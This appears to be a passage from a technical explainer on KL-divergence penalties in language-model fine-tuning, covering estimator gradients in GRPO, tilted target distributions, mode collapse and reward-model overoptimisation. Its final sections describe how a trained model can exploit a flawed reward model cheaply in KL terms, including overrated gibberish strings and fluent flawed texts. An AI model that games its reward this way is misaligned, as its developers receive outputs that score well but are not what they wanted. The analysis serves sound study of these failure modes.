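The true divergence for the 90% coin is 0.37 nats. The average of k1 is correct by definition, and the average of k3 is also correct because ρ averages to 1 over samples from π. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and it usually varies less when the two distributions are close. For a coin with 60% heads, its standard deviation is 0.005, compared with 0.20 for k1. For the 90% coin, the standard deviations are nearly equal, at 0.67 for k3 and 0.66 for k1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, that k3 loses its advantage when the distributions differ a lot, and that its variance can even be infinite.

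Another early approach, used in some open-source code, was to replace negative values of k1 with zero. For the 90% coin, this raises the average penalty from 0.37 to 0.53. But when the program treats the result as reward, the pull towards the fair coin is much weaker, with a slope of 0.59 instead of 2.20, because tails no longer reduces the penalty.

### What each estimate does as a loss

A good estimate of a quantity can have a useless gradient, because software that differentiates the estimate treats the samples as fixed and leaves out how the parameters affect which samples occur. The results for samples drawn from the current model are as follows.

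The gradient of k1 is ∇log π, since π0 is constant. This gradient averages to zero, as shown above, so using k1 as a loss adds noise to the gradient without penalizing divergence from π0.

The gradient of k2 is log(π/π0) · ∇log π, which is the same term k1 contributes when a program treats k1 as reward. The average of this term is the gradient of the reverse divergence KL(π||π0).

The gradient of k3 is (1 − ρ) · ∇log π. The 1 contributes nothing on average, and the rest gives

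−Σ π · (π0/π) · ∇log π = −Σ π0 · ∇log π = ∇KL(π0||π).

This is the gradient of the forward divergence, whose first argument is the reference model. A program that differentiates k3 therefore minimises the forward divergence, even though k3 correctly estimates the reverse one.

For the coins, the two gradients are almost the same near the reference and very different far from it. At 60%, 90% and 99% heads, the slope with respect to the probability of heads is 0.41, 2.2 and 4.6 for the reverse divergence, and 0.42, 4.4 and 49.5 for the forward divergence. The forward divergence heavily penalizes giving up an outcome that the reference produces. It is infinite for a coin that always lands heads, while the reverse divergence of that coin is 0.69.

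Liu and colleagues compare the factors that multiply ∇log π for a single sample. A positive factor lowers the token's probability, and a negative one raises it.

| Probability of the token under π, relative to π0 | k1 as loss | k2 as loss, or k1 as reward | k3 as loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as high | 1 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 10 times as high | 1 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| Equal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A tenth | 1 | −2.3 | −9 |
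| A hundredth | 1 | −4.6 | −99 |

With k3, the factor never exceeds 1, however much the model overuses a token. But if the model samples a token that it makes much less likely than π0 does, the factor can be enormous. This problem is worse for whole answers than for single tokens because their log-ratios are larger. If an answer is 10 nats less likely under π than under π0, ρ is about 22,000. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses whole-answer ratios and chooses k2 for this reason. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid with the value of k3 and the gradient of k2.

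Liu and colleagues' proof that using k2 as a loss is equivalent to using k1 in the reward treats the whole answer as one action. A loss that sums separate k2 terms for each token leaves out each token's effect on later divergence. In the two-token example, the optimal policy's divergence at the second token is 0.41 nats after an A and 0.33 after a B, so starting with B lowers later divergence by 0.08 nats. A penalty in the reward gives the first token credit for this reduction, but a token-by-token loss does not.

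### GRPO

The difference became important with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used for its reasoning model R1. GRPO has no value network, which saves the memory and computation of training a second large network. Instead, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Some versions also divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without that division, if one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25.

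GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, as Lambert notes, and estimates it with k3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes k3 as an unbiased estimator of the KL divergence. Its value is unbiased, but its gradient is not, and only the gradient of a loss affects training. With fresh samples, GRPO therefore trades reward against the forward divergence from the reference at each token, instead of optimising the KL-control objective.

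The two objectives have different optima. Suppose that heads earns a reward of 1, tails earns 0, and the reference coin is fair. At β = 1, the optimal coin lands tails 27% of the time under KL-control's reverse divergence and 29% under the forward divergence. At β = 0.1, it lands tails 0.005% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. As β shrinks, the probability of a bad outcome falls exponentially under the reverse divergence but roughly in proportion to β under the forward divergence. The formulas for the tilted distribution and for recovering rewards from a policy therefore do not hold for a model trained with GRPO's penalty.

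For text, GRPO's penalty may not correspond to any fixed objective. Shah and colleagues show that it uses the forward divergence at each token, evaluated on unfinished texts generated by the current model, and that its gradient ignores how the parameters affect which unfinished texts occur. They warn that such updates are not guaranteed to converge to an optimum.

GRPO has a related fault when it makes several updates from one batch. It multiplies the advantage by w = π/πold, but not the KL term, although the samples for both come from πold. Zhang and colleagues identified this omission and derived the corrected term w · k3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the same correction in DeepSeek's own training. The correction works because the ratio w has a gradient too, w · ∇log π, so that

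∇(w · k3) = w · ( k3 + 1 − ρ ) · ∇log π = −w · log ρ · ∇log π.

The terms that made k3 a forward divergence cancel, leaving the reverse-KL gradient for that token. The correction therefore matters even for the first update from a batch, when w equals 1, as long as the software differentiates w. The corrected gradient still omits the token's effect on later divergence.

According to DeepSeek, the earlier instability arose because tokens that had become much less likely than under the reference received huge weights, and the resulting noise gradually degraded the model's text. This explanation matches the last rows of the table. DeepSeek used the correction together with three other stabilising measures, so the model's results provide little evidence of the correction's separate effect.

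### Tests of the alternatives

Shah and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing k1 and k3 each as reward and as loss. They began with short binary sequences, for which they could compute the true gradient, and found that only k1 as reward had low bias. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems, with fresh samples for every update and β between 0.05 and 1.

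| Estimate | Place | Gradient correct on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | No | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 | Loss | No | Stable |

When k1 in the loss did not destabilise training, the results were about the same as with no penalty, as expected from its average gradient of zero. The collapse with k3 as reward also has a plausible explanation. Its average gradient is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient, which for the 90% coin is 2.2 − 4.4 = −2.2. This has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the coin further from the reference. The penalty is 2.39 for tails and 0.14 for heads, so a learner with this penalty in its reward produces tails even less often.

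Of the two stable versions, k1 as reward gave better models than k3 as a loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative gain in accuracy for Qwen was 6.2% on mathematics tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the relative gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. Using either estimate in both the reward and the loss, which also gives a correct gradient, beat k3 as a loss too.

The result supports the theory, but the correct gradient may not be the only cause. Lower values of β gave better scores with both methods, and the same β can give penalties of different strength for two different divergences, so some of k1's advantage could come from a weaker effective constraint. Shah and colleagues measured the forward divergence and the variety of the models' output during training, and concluded that neither directly explains the difference. A comparison at equal divergence from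 the reference, like the one Rafailov and colleagues made for DPO, would be more informative.

They also tested asynchronous training, in which the model keeps updating while older copies of it are still generating answers. None of the four versions has a correct gradient in this setting. The same two versions still remained stable with samples up to 20 updates old, while training without a penalty was unstable. Of the two, k1 as reward again gave the better final scores.

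Zhang and colleagues reported larger gains on competition problems, but their experiment is harder to interpret. They trained Qwen3-4B with corrected gradients and compared it with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty. After 400 steps, one of their reverse-KL versions solved 51% of the 2025 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 45% for DAPO and 34% for GRPO. The direction of the divergence made no consistent difference. Of two otherwise similar versions, the forward-KL one did better on the 2024 problems (59% to 45%) and the reverse-KL one did better on the 2025 problems (53% to 47%). Their method also replaces the reference model periodically and clips the ratios differently from GRPO, so the 17-point lead over GRPO cannot be attributed to the corrected KL term.

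## The distribution that the objective aims at

PPO with a KL penalty, DPO and most of the steering methods approximate the same tilted distribution, so its shape limits what they can achieve. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this distribution is the real aim of training. They argue that maximising reward alone makes a model write the same text over and over, and that the KL penalty prevents this by turning the task into Bayesian inference. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models.

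### From a single text to a posterior

If one text has a higher reward than all others, the best model without the penalty writes that text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse and point out that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent it. When several texts tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal. In the two-token example, AB and BB both have a reward of 1, and a mathematics problem with a reward of 1 for a correct answer usually has many optimal texts. Reward models output finely graded scores, so ties are rare and the argument for collapse applies almost exactly.

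Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that a full distribution is useful even for a translation or a summary, where a single best text might seem enough. They say that the distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most probable text is often poor.

The effect of the penalty follows from an identity, in which π* is the tilted distribution and Z its normalising constant:

E[r] − β · KL(π||π0) = β · log Z − β · KL(π||π*).

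Dymetman gives a proof that needs no calculus. By the definition of π*, every text y satisfies

log( π*(y)/π0(y) ) = r(y)/β − log Z.

Averaging both sides over texts from π turns the left side into KL(π||π0) − KL(π||π*) and the right side into E[r]/β − log Z. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives the identity. Since log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions, π* is the only optimum.

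The reference model in the two-token example is 0.41 nats from π*, so its objective value is 0.5 · 0.41, or about 0.2, below the optimum.

In Bayesian terms, π0 is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior, just as for the trajectories of a controlled system. Training approximates the posterior by minimising the reverse KL divergence to it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley see the main benefit of this view as separating the choice of target from the choice of how to approximate it. A model can fail because its developers chose a bad target or because training did not reach a good one. Steering a frozen model is another way to sample from the posterior.

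The weak point of this reading is that nothing in Bayesian inference determines β. Halving β squares exp(r/β), which has the same effect as counting the same evidence twice. Korbak, Perez and Buckley admit that their view offers little guidance on choosing such settings, and that it does not explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, as Bai et al. (2022) found.

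The tilted distribution offers a partial explanation. If the rewards of the reference model's texts are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ · √(2 · KL), which is two standard deviations at 2 nats and four at 8 nats. But this relation holds across the optima for different values of β, while Bai et al. measured models during training.

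### Choosing the target first

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, start from the target instead of the reward. A developer lists some features of texts and the share of texts that should have each one. For example, every text should be about sports, and half of all texts should mention a woman. Many distributions satisfy such constraints, and the method picks the one with the lowest KL divergence from the reference model. It has the form

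p(y) = π0(y) · exp( λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + … ) / Z,

where φ is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it does not. To find the numbers λ, a program samples texts from the reference model, weights each by the exponential factor, and adjusts λ until the weighted shares match the desired ones. If every text must have a feature, the target simply drops the texts without it and rescales the rest.

Suppose the reference model mentions a woman in 20% of its texts. With λ = log 4 = 1.39, these texts have a total weight of 0.2 · 4 = 0.8, the same as the others, so they now make up half of the total. Each text that mentions a woman becomes 2.5 times as probable, and the relative probabilities within each group stay the same. The divergence from the reference is only 0.22 nats.

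A model that maximises reward alone cannot learn to mention women in 50% of its texts from a reward for mentioning them, because it would mention one in every text. With a KL penalty and β = 1/1.39 = 0.72, a reward of 1 for each text that mentions a woman has exactly the 50% target as its optimum. Korbak and colleagues' paper on distribution matching concludes that rewards for single texts cannot define such a constraint, which is too strong when there is a KL penalty. More generally, the reward β · log(p/π0) makes the target distribution p the optimum, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to recover a mixture of two Gaussians exactly.

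Such a reward cannot specify the 50% directly. If the reference model mentioned women in 10% of its texts, the same reward and β would give 31%. Khalifa and colleagues' method works out the right λ from samples. *MaD-RL* (2026) instead counts how often the model currently produces each category of answer and calculates rewards from these estimated frequencies, so the rewards change as the shares approach the target.

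Like the tilted distribution, p is hard to sample from directly, so Khalifa and colleagues train a model π by minimising the forward divergence KL(p||π), an approach called distribution matching. The update for a sampled text is ∇log π multiplied by P/π, where P is the target before normalisation. A text therefore gets more weight the more probable it is under the target relative to the model. The samples can also come from an older copy of the model, which the current model replaces whenever it is closer to the target.

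These weights average to Z. Korbak and colleagues subtracted Z from each weight as a baseline, which reduces noise in the same way as the value network's estimate in PPO. The subtraction also makes the weight negative for any text that the model produces too often.

### Ten tasks for a small model

Korbak and colleagues tested the methods on ten tasks, using versions of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and texts of 40 tokens. Six tasks required a feature in every text, such as the word "amazing", a word from a list of science terms, or positive sentiment. The averages over these six tasks are:

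| Method | Texts with the feature | KL from the original model | Overlap between texts (Self-BLEU-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7% | 0 | 0.81 |
| Reward only | 100% | 79.6 | 0.96 |
| KL-control | 91% | 5.9 | 0.91 |
| Distribution matching | 60% | 3.7 | 0.88 |
| Distribution matching with baseline | 60% | 3.2 | 0.88 |

KL-control satisfied the constraints more often, while distribution matching stayed closer to the original model and produced more varied texts. Neither reached its own optimum. The original model used a science word in 6% of its texts. Keeping only those texts, with their relative probabilities unchanged, would give a divergence from the original model of −log 0.06, or 2.8 nats. When the reward is 1 or 0, no KL-control optimum has a larger divergence, whatever the value of β. The KL-control model ended at 5.9 nats, so it must have changed much more than how often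 science words appear.

A likely reason is that the program adapted β to hold the divergence at 6 nats, which no optimum for this task can reach. The comparison is therefore unfair to KL-control. Distribution matching with the baseline used a science word in only 54% of its texts at a divergence of 2.1 nats, although 0.9 nats would have been enough for that share.

The baseline mainly reduced the number of samples needed. On the "amazing" task, with batches of 256 texts, the model with the baseline reached 50% after a million samples, and the model without it never did. Korbak and colleagues also estimate that the baseline brought the models closer to their targets, but these estimates are noisy. One gives a KL-control model zero divergence from a target that requires "WikiLeaks" in every text, although only 68% of the model's texts contained it.

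The other four tasks required a certain share of texts to have a given feature, and Korbak and colleagues ran only distribution matching on them. When the goal was to mention women in half of all biographies, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.81, apparently on a scale where 1 means the model meets the goal. The divergence from the original model was 0.66 nats.

### Is reinforcement learning the wrong framework?

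Korbak, Perez and Buckley infer that RLHF succeeds because of divergence minimisation rather than reward maximisation. Their evidence is what they call a double dissociation: reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation ruins the model, while divergence minimisation works well without reinforcement learning.

The reward-only models in the table support the first half of the argument. One learned to repeat "amazing" several times in every sentence. But the result depends on the task. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes training with β = 0 as common for tasks with checkable answers, including at large scale, although it warns of collapse there too.

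The second half has a more basic problem, because although distribution matching doesn't use a reinforcement learning objective, its target still contains the preferences that a reward would express. Without the factor exp(r/β), the target would be the reference model itself, and minimising the divergence would teach the model nothing. The argument shows that one can train a model without treating it as a reward maximiser, but not that the reward contributes little.

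The two sides of the identity are the same function of π, so no training result can show that a model approximated a posterior instead of maximising penalised reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley's claim that language models have no notion of state is true only if a complete text counts as one action. The Bayesian description seems more useful for choosing a target distribution, and the control description for assigning credit to individual tokens.

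### Two correct answers

According to Korbak, Perez and Buckley, the Bayesian view explains how KL-regularised training keeps the original model's diversity. In practice, trained models often lose much of it. This may be because the target itself is narrow, because the model cannot represent a varied target, or because training stops before the model reaches one.

Suppose that a question has two correct answers. The reference model gives the first with probability 10% and the second with probability 2%, and is wrong the rest of the time. Both correct answers earn 1, and wrong ones earn 0. The optimal probabilities are:

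| | First answer | Second answer | Wrong | Ratio of first to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 2% | 88% | 5 |
| β = 1 | 22.5% | 4.5% | 73% | 5 |
| β = 0.2 | 79.4% | 15.9% | 4.7% | 5 |
| β = 0.05 | 83.3% | 16.7% | almost 0 | 5 |

Tilting multiplies the probabilities of both correct answers by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 5 to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove this for both reverse and forward KL penalties in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Lowering β never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

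The paper's title overstates this result. When correct answers have equal rewards, the target is exactly as varied among them as the reference model was, so a model that matches the target neither gains nor loses diversity among correct answers.

The target narrows when rewards differ and β is small. If the second answer earned 1.1 instead of 1, the two answers would be equally probable at β = 0.062, and at β = 0.01 the second would be 4,400 times as probable. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that at β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equally likely texts about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. In a simulation with two high-reward regions, they calculated that the preferred region should change at β = 0.132, and the trained policies did prefer different regions at β = 0.15 and 0.10.

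*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that KL regularisation prevents collapse because its optimum gives every answer a positive probability. This is mathematically correct, but a positive probability can be so small, 10⁻⁴³ for example, that the answer will never be sampled in practice.

### Limited models and unfinished training

The direction of the KL divergence matters when the model cannot represent the target. For example, the target may assign probability one half to each of the texts AA and BB, while the model samples the two tokens independently. Minimising the reverse divergence gives a model that always produces AA or one that always produces BB. Minimising the forward divergence gives a model that samples A and B with equal probability at each position, so half of its texts are AB or BA, which have zero probability under the target. The minimum is 0.69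 nats in both cases. A model that conditions the second token on the first can match the target exactly, so both directions give the same result.

Large language models are probably closer to this flexible case, since next-token models can in principle represent any distribution over texts. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore consider the usual contrast between the two directions misleading for these models. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), by contrast, blame the reverse divergence for the loss of diversity in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. Their target drops the incorrect answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones, which is the limit of the tilted distribution as β goes to zero. They approximate it using a family of divergences between reverse and forward KL. On theorems written for the proof checker Lean, their method had better coverage than every earlier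 method they compared. If changing the divergence changes the diversity while the target stays the same, at least some of the loss of diversity must arise in training.

In a small example, the first answer, the second answer and "wrong" each have one adjustable score, and exponentiating and normalising the scores gives the probabilities. Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, without a KL penalty. Each score changes in proportion to the outcome's probability times its advantage, so the first answer's score initially rises five times as fast as the second's. By the time the model is right 90% of the time, the ratio of the two correct answers' probabilities has grown from 5 to 33. At 99%, it is above 100.

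A KL penalty would eventually restore the ratio of 5, but its effect is very weak. At a ratio of 100 and β = 0.001, the penalised reward of the first answer is only 0.001 · log 20 ≈ 0.003 lower than that of the second. Noise in the gradient can easily hide this difference, and by then the model rarely samples the second answer.

GX-Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random number that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with the standard objective collapsed to a single number. Most settled on 1, which the original model already preferred, so the other collapsed runs must have settled on 2. The target distribution cannot explain those runs, because it still favors 1 when both answers earn the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the objective, but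 training seems to have caused at least part of it.

Their remedy, MARA, takes the most probable good answer in a batch as an anchor and raises the reward of every other good answer by β times the log of the ratio of the anchor's reference probability to that answer's. At β = 0.2, the second answer in the example would have a reward of 1 + 0.2 · log 5 = 1.32, and both answers would be equally probable under the target distribution. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA gave the two numbers about equally often.

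MARA's advantage was smaller on open-ended questions. The untrained model and GRPO both averaged 4.0 distinct kinds of answer, while the two versions of MARA averaged 4.1 and 4.6, with standard errors of about 0.25. A drawback of the new target is that it ignores the reference model's preferences among texts above the reward threshold. A clear solution and a garbled one with the same correct result would be equally probable, and there are many more ways to write a garbled one.

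*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to reward maximisation itself, which the KL term only counteracts. It divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The KL penalty is then needed only to keep the model near the reference.

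### Targets that sharpen the reference model

Some newer training methods have targets that widen the probability gap between equally correct answers. In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer to the question. This copy, the teacher, supplies a probability for every token, which is much more information than one reward per answer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) derives the optimum of this method with a KL penalty. The optimum reweights the reference model's answers by how much more probable each becomes, on average, once the teacher has seen a correct answer.

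In the example with two correct answers, suppose that showing the teacher one of them triples its probability and leaves the other's unchanged. If the demonstrations come from the model's own correct answers, five out of six show the first answer. Without a KL penalty, the first round raises the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's from 5 to 10, and a second round starting from the new model raises it to 26. With β = 1, the first round raises it to 7.

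Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO in a small problem with two rewarded regions. GRPO covered both regions at every positive β they tried, while self-distillation always ended up in only one. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs with several valid routes. Self-distillation did well with one attempt per graph, but further attempts rarely solved graphs that the first had missed. It solved nothing on a test that required variety because some routes were blocked. GRPO's routes were not very varied either until they added a reward for using different ones.

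Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, study a model whose reward is its own log-probability, log π0(y). The tilted distribution is then proportional to

π0(y)^(1 + 1/β),

called a power distribution. At β = 1, it squares every probability and normalises the result, which changes a ratio of 5 between two answers to 25.

This can improve accuracy without any information about which answers are correct. If the 88% probability of a wrong answer in the example is split evenly among 88 answers, squaring the probabilities and renormalizing raises the share of correct answers from 12% to 54%. If it all belongs to one wrong answer, the share falls to 1.3%. Tomihari and Sato prove that the gain depends on the covariance between correctness and log-probability. They also show that lowering the temperature for each token separately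 gives a different distribution, because it ignores how concentrated the possible continuations are. On reasoning tasks, a model trained on samples from the power distribution matched or exceeded direct sampling from it, with much less computation per answer.

These results bear on whether reinforcement learning teaches models to reason or only sharpens what they already do, which is disputed. Tomihari and Sato cite Karan and Du (2026), who found that sampling from a model's power distribution, without further training, can match or exceed the performance of models trained with reinforcement learning. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* likewise found that sharpening at sampling time was competitive with training on task rewards, but that using reinforcement learning to sharpen a model's distribution was highly unstable.

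Tomihari and Sato also cite Yue et al. (2025), who found that trained models often do better than their base models with few attempts per problem but can do worse with many. The KL-control target cannot cause this decline on the training problems. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, tilting raises the probability of every correct answer, so the chance of at least one success rises for any number of attempts. A decline on those problems must come from training that did not reach the target, and on new problems it may also come from poor generalisation.

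## How far the KL penalty protects against a flawed reward

Even a model that matched the tilted distribution exactly would be only as good as the reward that tilts it. Developers use the KL penalty to keep the model near texts that the reward model scores correctly. Whether this works depends on how much the model can change while the divergence stays small.

### What rare behaviour costs

If an outcome has probability p under the reference model, making it certain costs log(1/p) nats, or 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million outcome. Producing it only some of the time is much cheaper. Raising its probability from p to a, with everything else scaled down proportionally, costs

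a · log(a/p) + (1 − a) · log( (1 − a)/(1 − p) ).

| Reference probability | 1% of answers | 10% of answers | 50% of answers | Every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.01 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| One in a million | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| One in a trillion | 0.22 | 2.4 | 13.1 | 27.6 |

With about one nat, a model can do something in a tenth of its answers that the reference does once in a million.

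Whether training incurs that penalty depends on the reward. Suppose the reward model overrates one rare kind of text, which the reference produces with probability p, and scores all other text equally. The tilted distribution produces the overrated kind more than half the time once that text's extra reward exceeds roughly β · log(1/p). For a one-in-a-million text, this threshold is 1.4 at β = 0.1 and 0.28 at β = 0.02. It is lower for behaviour that the reference often produces, such as the carbon chains with which the molecule model exploited its reward.

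Developers often quote divergence per token, which makes it look small. A limit of 0.05 nats per token allows 50 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is enough for the model to always write a text that the reference would write once in 5 · 10²¹ attempts. The model can also concentrate its divergence in one part of the text. For example, it can diverge by 14 nats on an unusual opening and then continue as the reference would after that opening, which adds no further divergence.

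The penalty works much better against gibberish exploits than against fluent ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for strings of tokens that Starling 7B, an open reward model, overrates. Their best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama 2 chat model. Writing it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Fluent texts with a flaw that the reward model misses add far less divergence.

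### Overoptimisation curves

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements would have been too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

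They used two methods of optimisation: PPO, and best-of-n sampling with the proxy score choosing among the n answers. The divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula. If an answer scores higher than a fraction u of the reference model's answers, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n · uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

provided that no two answers tie. For n = 1,000 this is 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 it is 10.0.

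With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score fitted these curves:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

PPO: d · (a − b · log d).

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence. Under the PPO curve, the whole gain is lost at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. The PPO formula probably fails close to the reference, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

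Larger proxies and more training comparisons both raised the peak gold score, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also began to fall at a much higher divergence. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. For example, best-of-n can make no text more than n times as probable, so with n = 1,000 a one-in-a-million text appears at most once in a thousand answers. Another policy with nearly the same divergence, 6.2 nats, can write that text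 half the time.

Gao and colleagues found that runs with different values of β reached the same gold score at the same divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did increase the proxy score at a given divergence. This increase is expected in theory, because the tilted distribution has the highest proxy score of any policy with the same divergence, but the theory does not guarantee a higher true reward. They set β to zero in all their other experiments. They warn that their finding about the penalty may be sensitive to the training settings, and PPO's limit on each update was still slowing the drift from the reference.

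A follow-up with newer models concerns the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a simple model in which the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, they prove that no method can raise the average true reward by more than

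σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2sM) } ),

where s is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K is the same square-root law that tilting a normal distribution gives. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the others. The best a policy can do is pick the top relevant answer among those 2M, and the highest of m normal draws is at most about σ · √(2 log m) above the mean. A developer should therefore increase the divergence budget with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats.

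In their experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992. The fit to log M was almost as good, at 0.990, but the fits to √M and M were much worse, at 0.80 and 0.57. The evidence for √(log M) over log M was clearer for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

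Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and approximated the tilted distribution directly by reweighting 8,192 answers per prompt, without training any policies. The divergence of such a reweighting cannot exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats, so the results don't extend to the larger divergences that reinforcement learning can reach. Both studies also use a model as the judge, so they don't measure any gap between what human judges choose and what they want. Overoptimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Rafailov and others that found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods.

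### Errors with heavy tails

Random noise in the reward is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose that the measured reward is the true value V plus an error X, and that the two are independent under the reference model. Then

exp( (V + X)/β ) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β),

so tilting changes the distribution of V exactly as it would if the reward had no error. The error only wastes some of the divergence. If V and X are both normal with the same variance, half of the gain in measured reward is real, however far the optimisation goes. Kwa and colleagues prove a more general version. If V and X are independent and have light tails, and V has no upper limit, the average true value under the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

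Their main theorem is about heavy tails, which means that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). In that case some policies have an arbitrarily high measured reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. To find one, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t. These outputs alone add at least c to the average reward. The cost is about

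(c/t) · log( 1/P(reward > t) ).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, and the cost levels off. For c = 10, the costs in nats are:

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | Cost if P(reward > t) = t⁻³ | Cost if P(reward > t) = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
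| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy differs from the reference in only one answer in 100,000. If the true value has a light tail, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, even though the measured reward soars. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Under these conditions, changing β doesn't help, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every β, so the tilted distribution does not exist.

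The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a bounded reward rules the problem out. A language model with a limit on answer length has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards are bounded, although the bound may be too high to help. Clipping the reward reduces the bound but can introduce another error. A trading program with clipped rewards, for example, might be penalized no more for a huge loss than for a moderate one.

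Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two open reward models. Starling's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. On random tokens, the other, smaller model's scores were also approximately normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. So heavy tails probably do not explain the overoptimisation observed so far. They suspect it comes from dependence between the error and the true value, whereas their reassuring theorem assumes the two are independent.

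One of their examples shows how little dependence between the error and the true value is enough to make selection fail. The true value has a standard normal distribution. The error is zero when the true value is beyond ±1, and normal with standard deviation 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every true value. Yet almost all of the highest scores come from mediocre outputs with a large error, because a standard deviation of 2 produces extreme scores far more often than a standard deviation of 1. Selecting outputs with ever higher scores brings the average true value back to zero.

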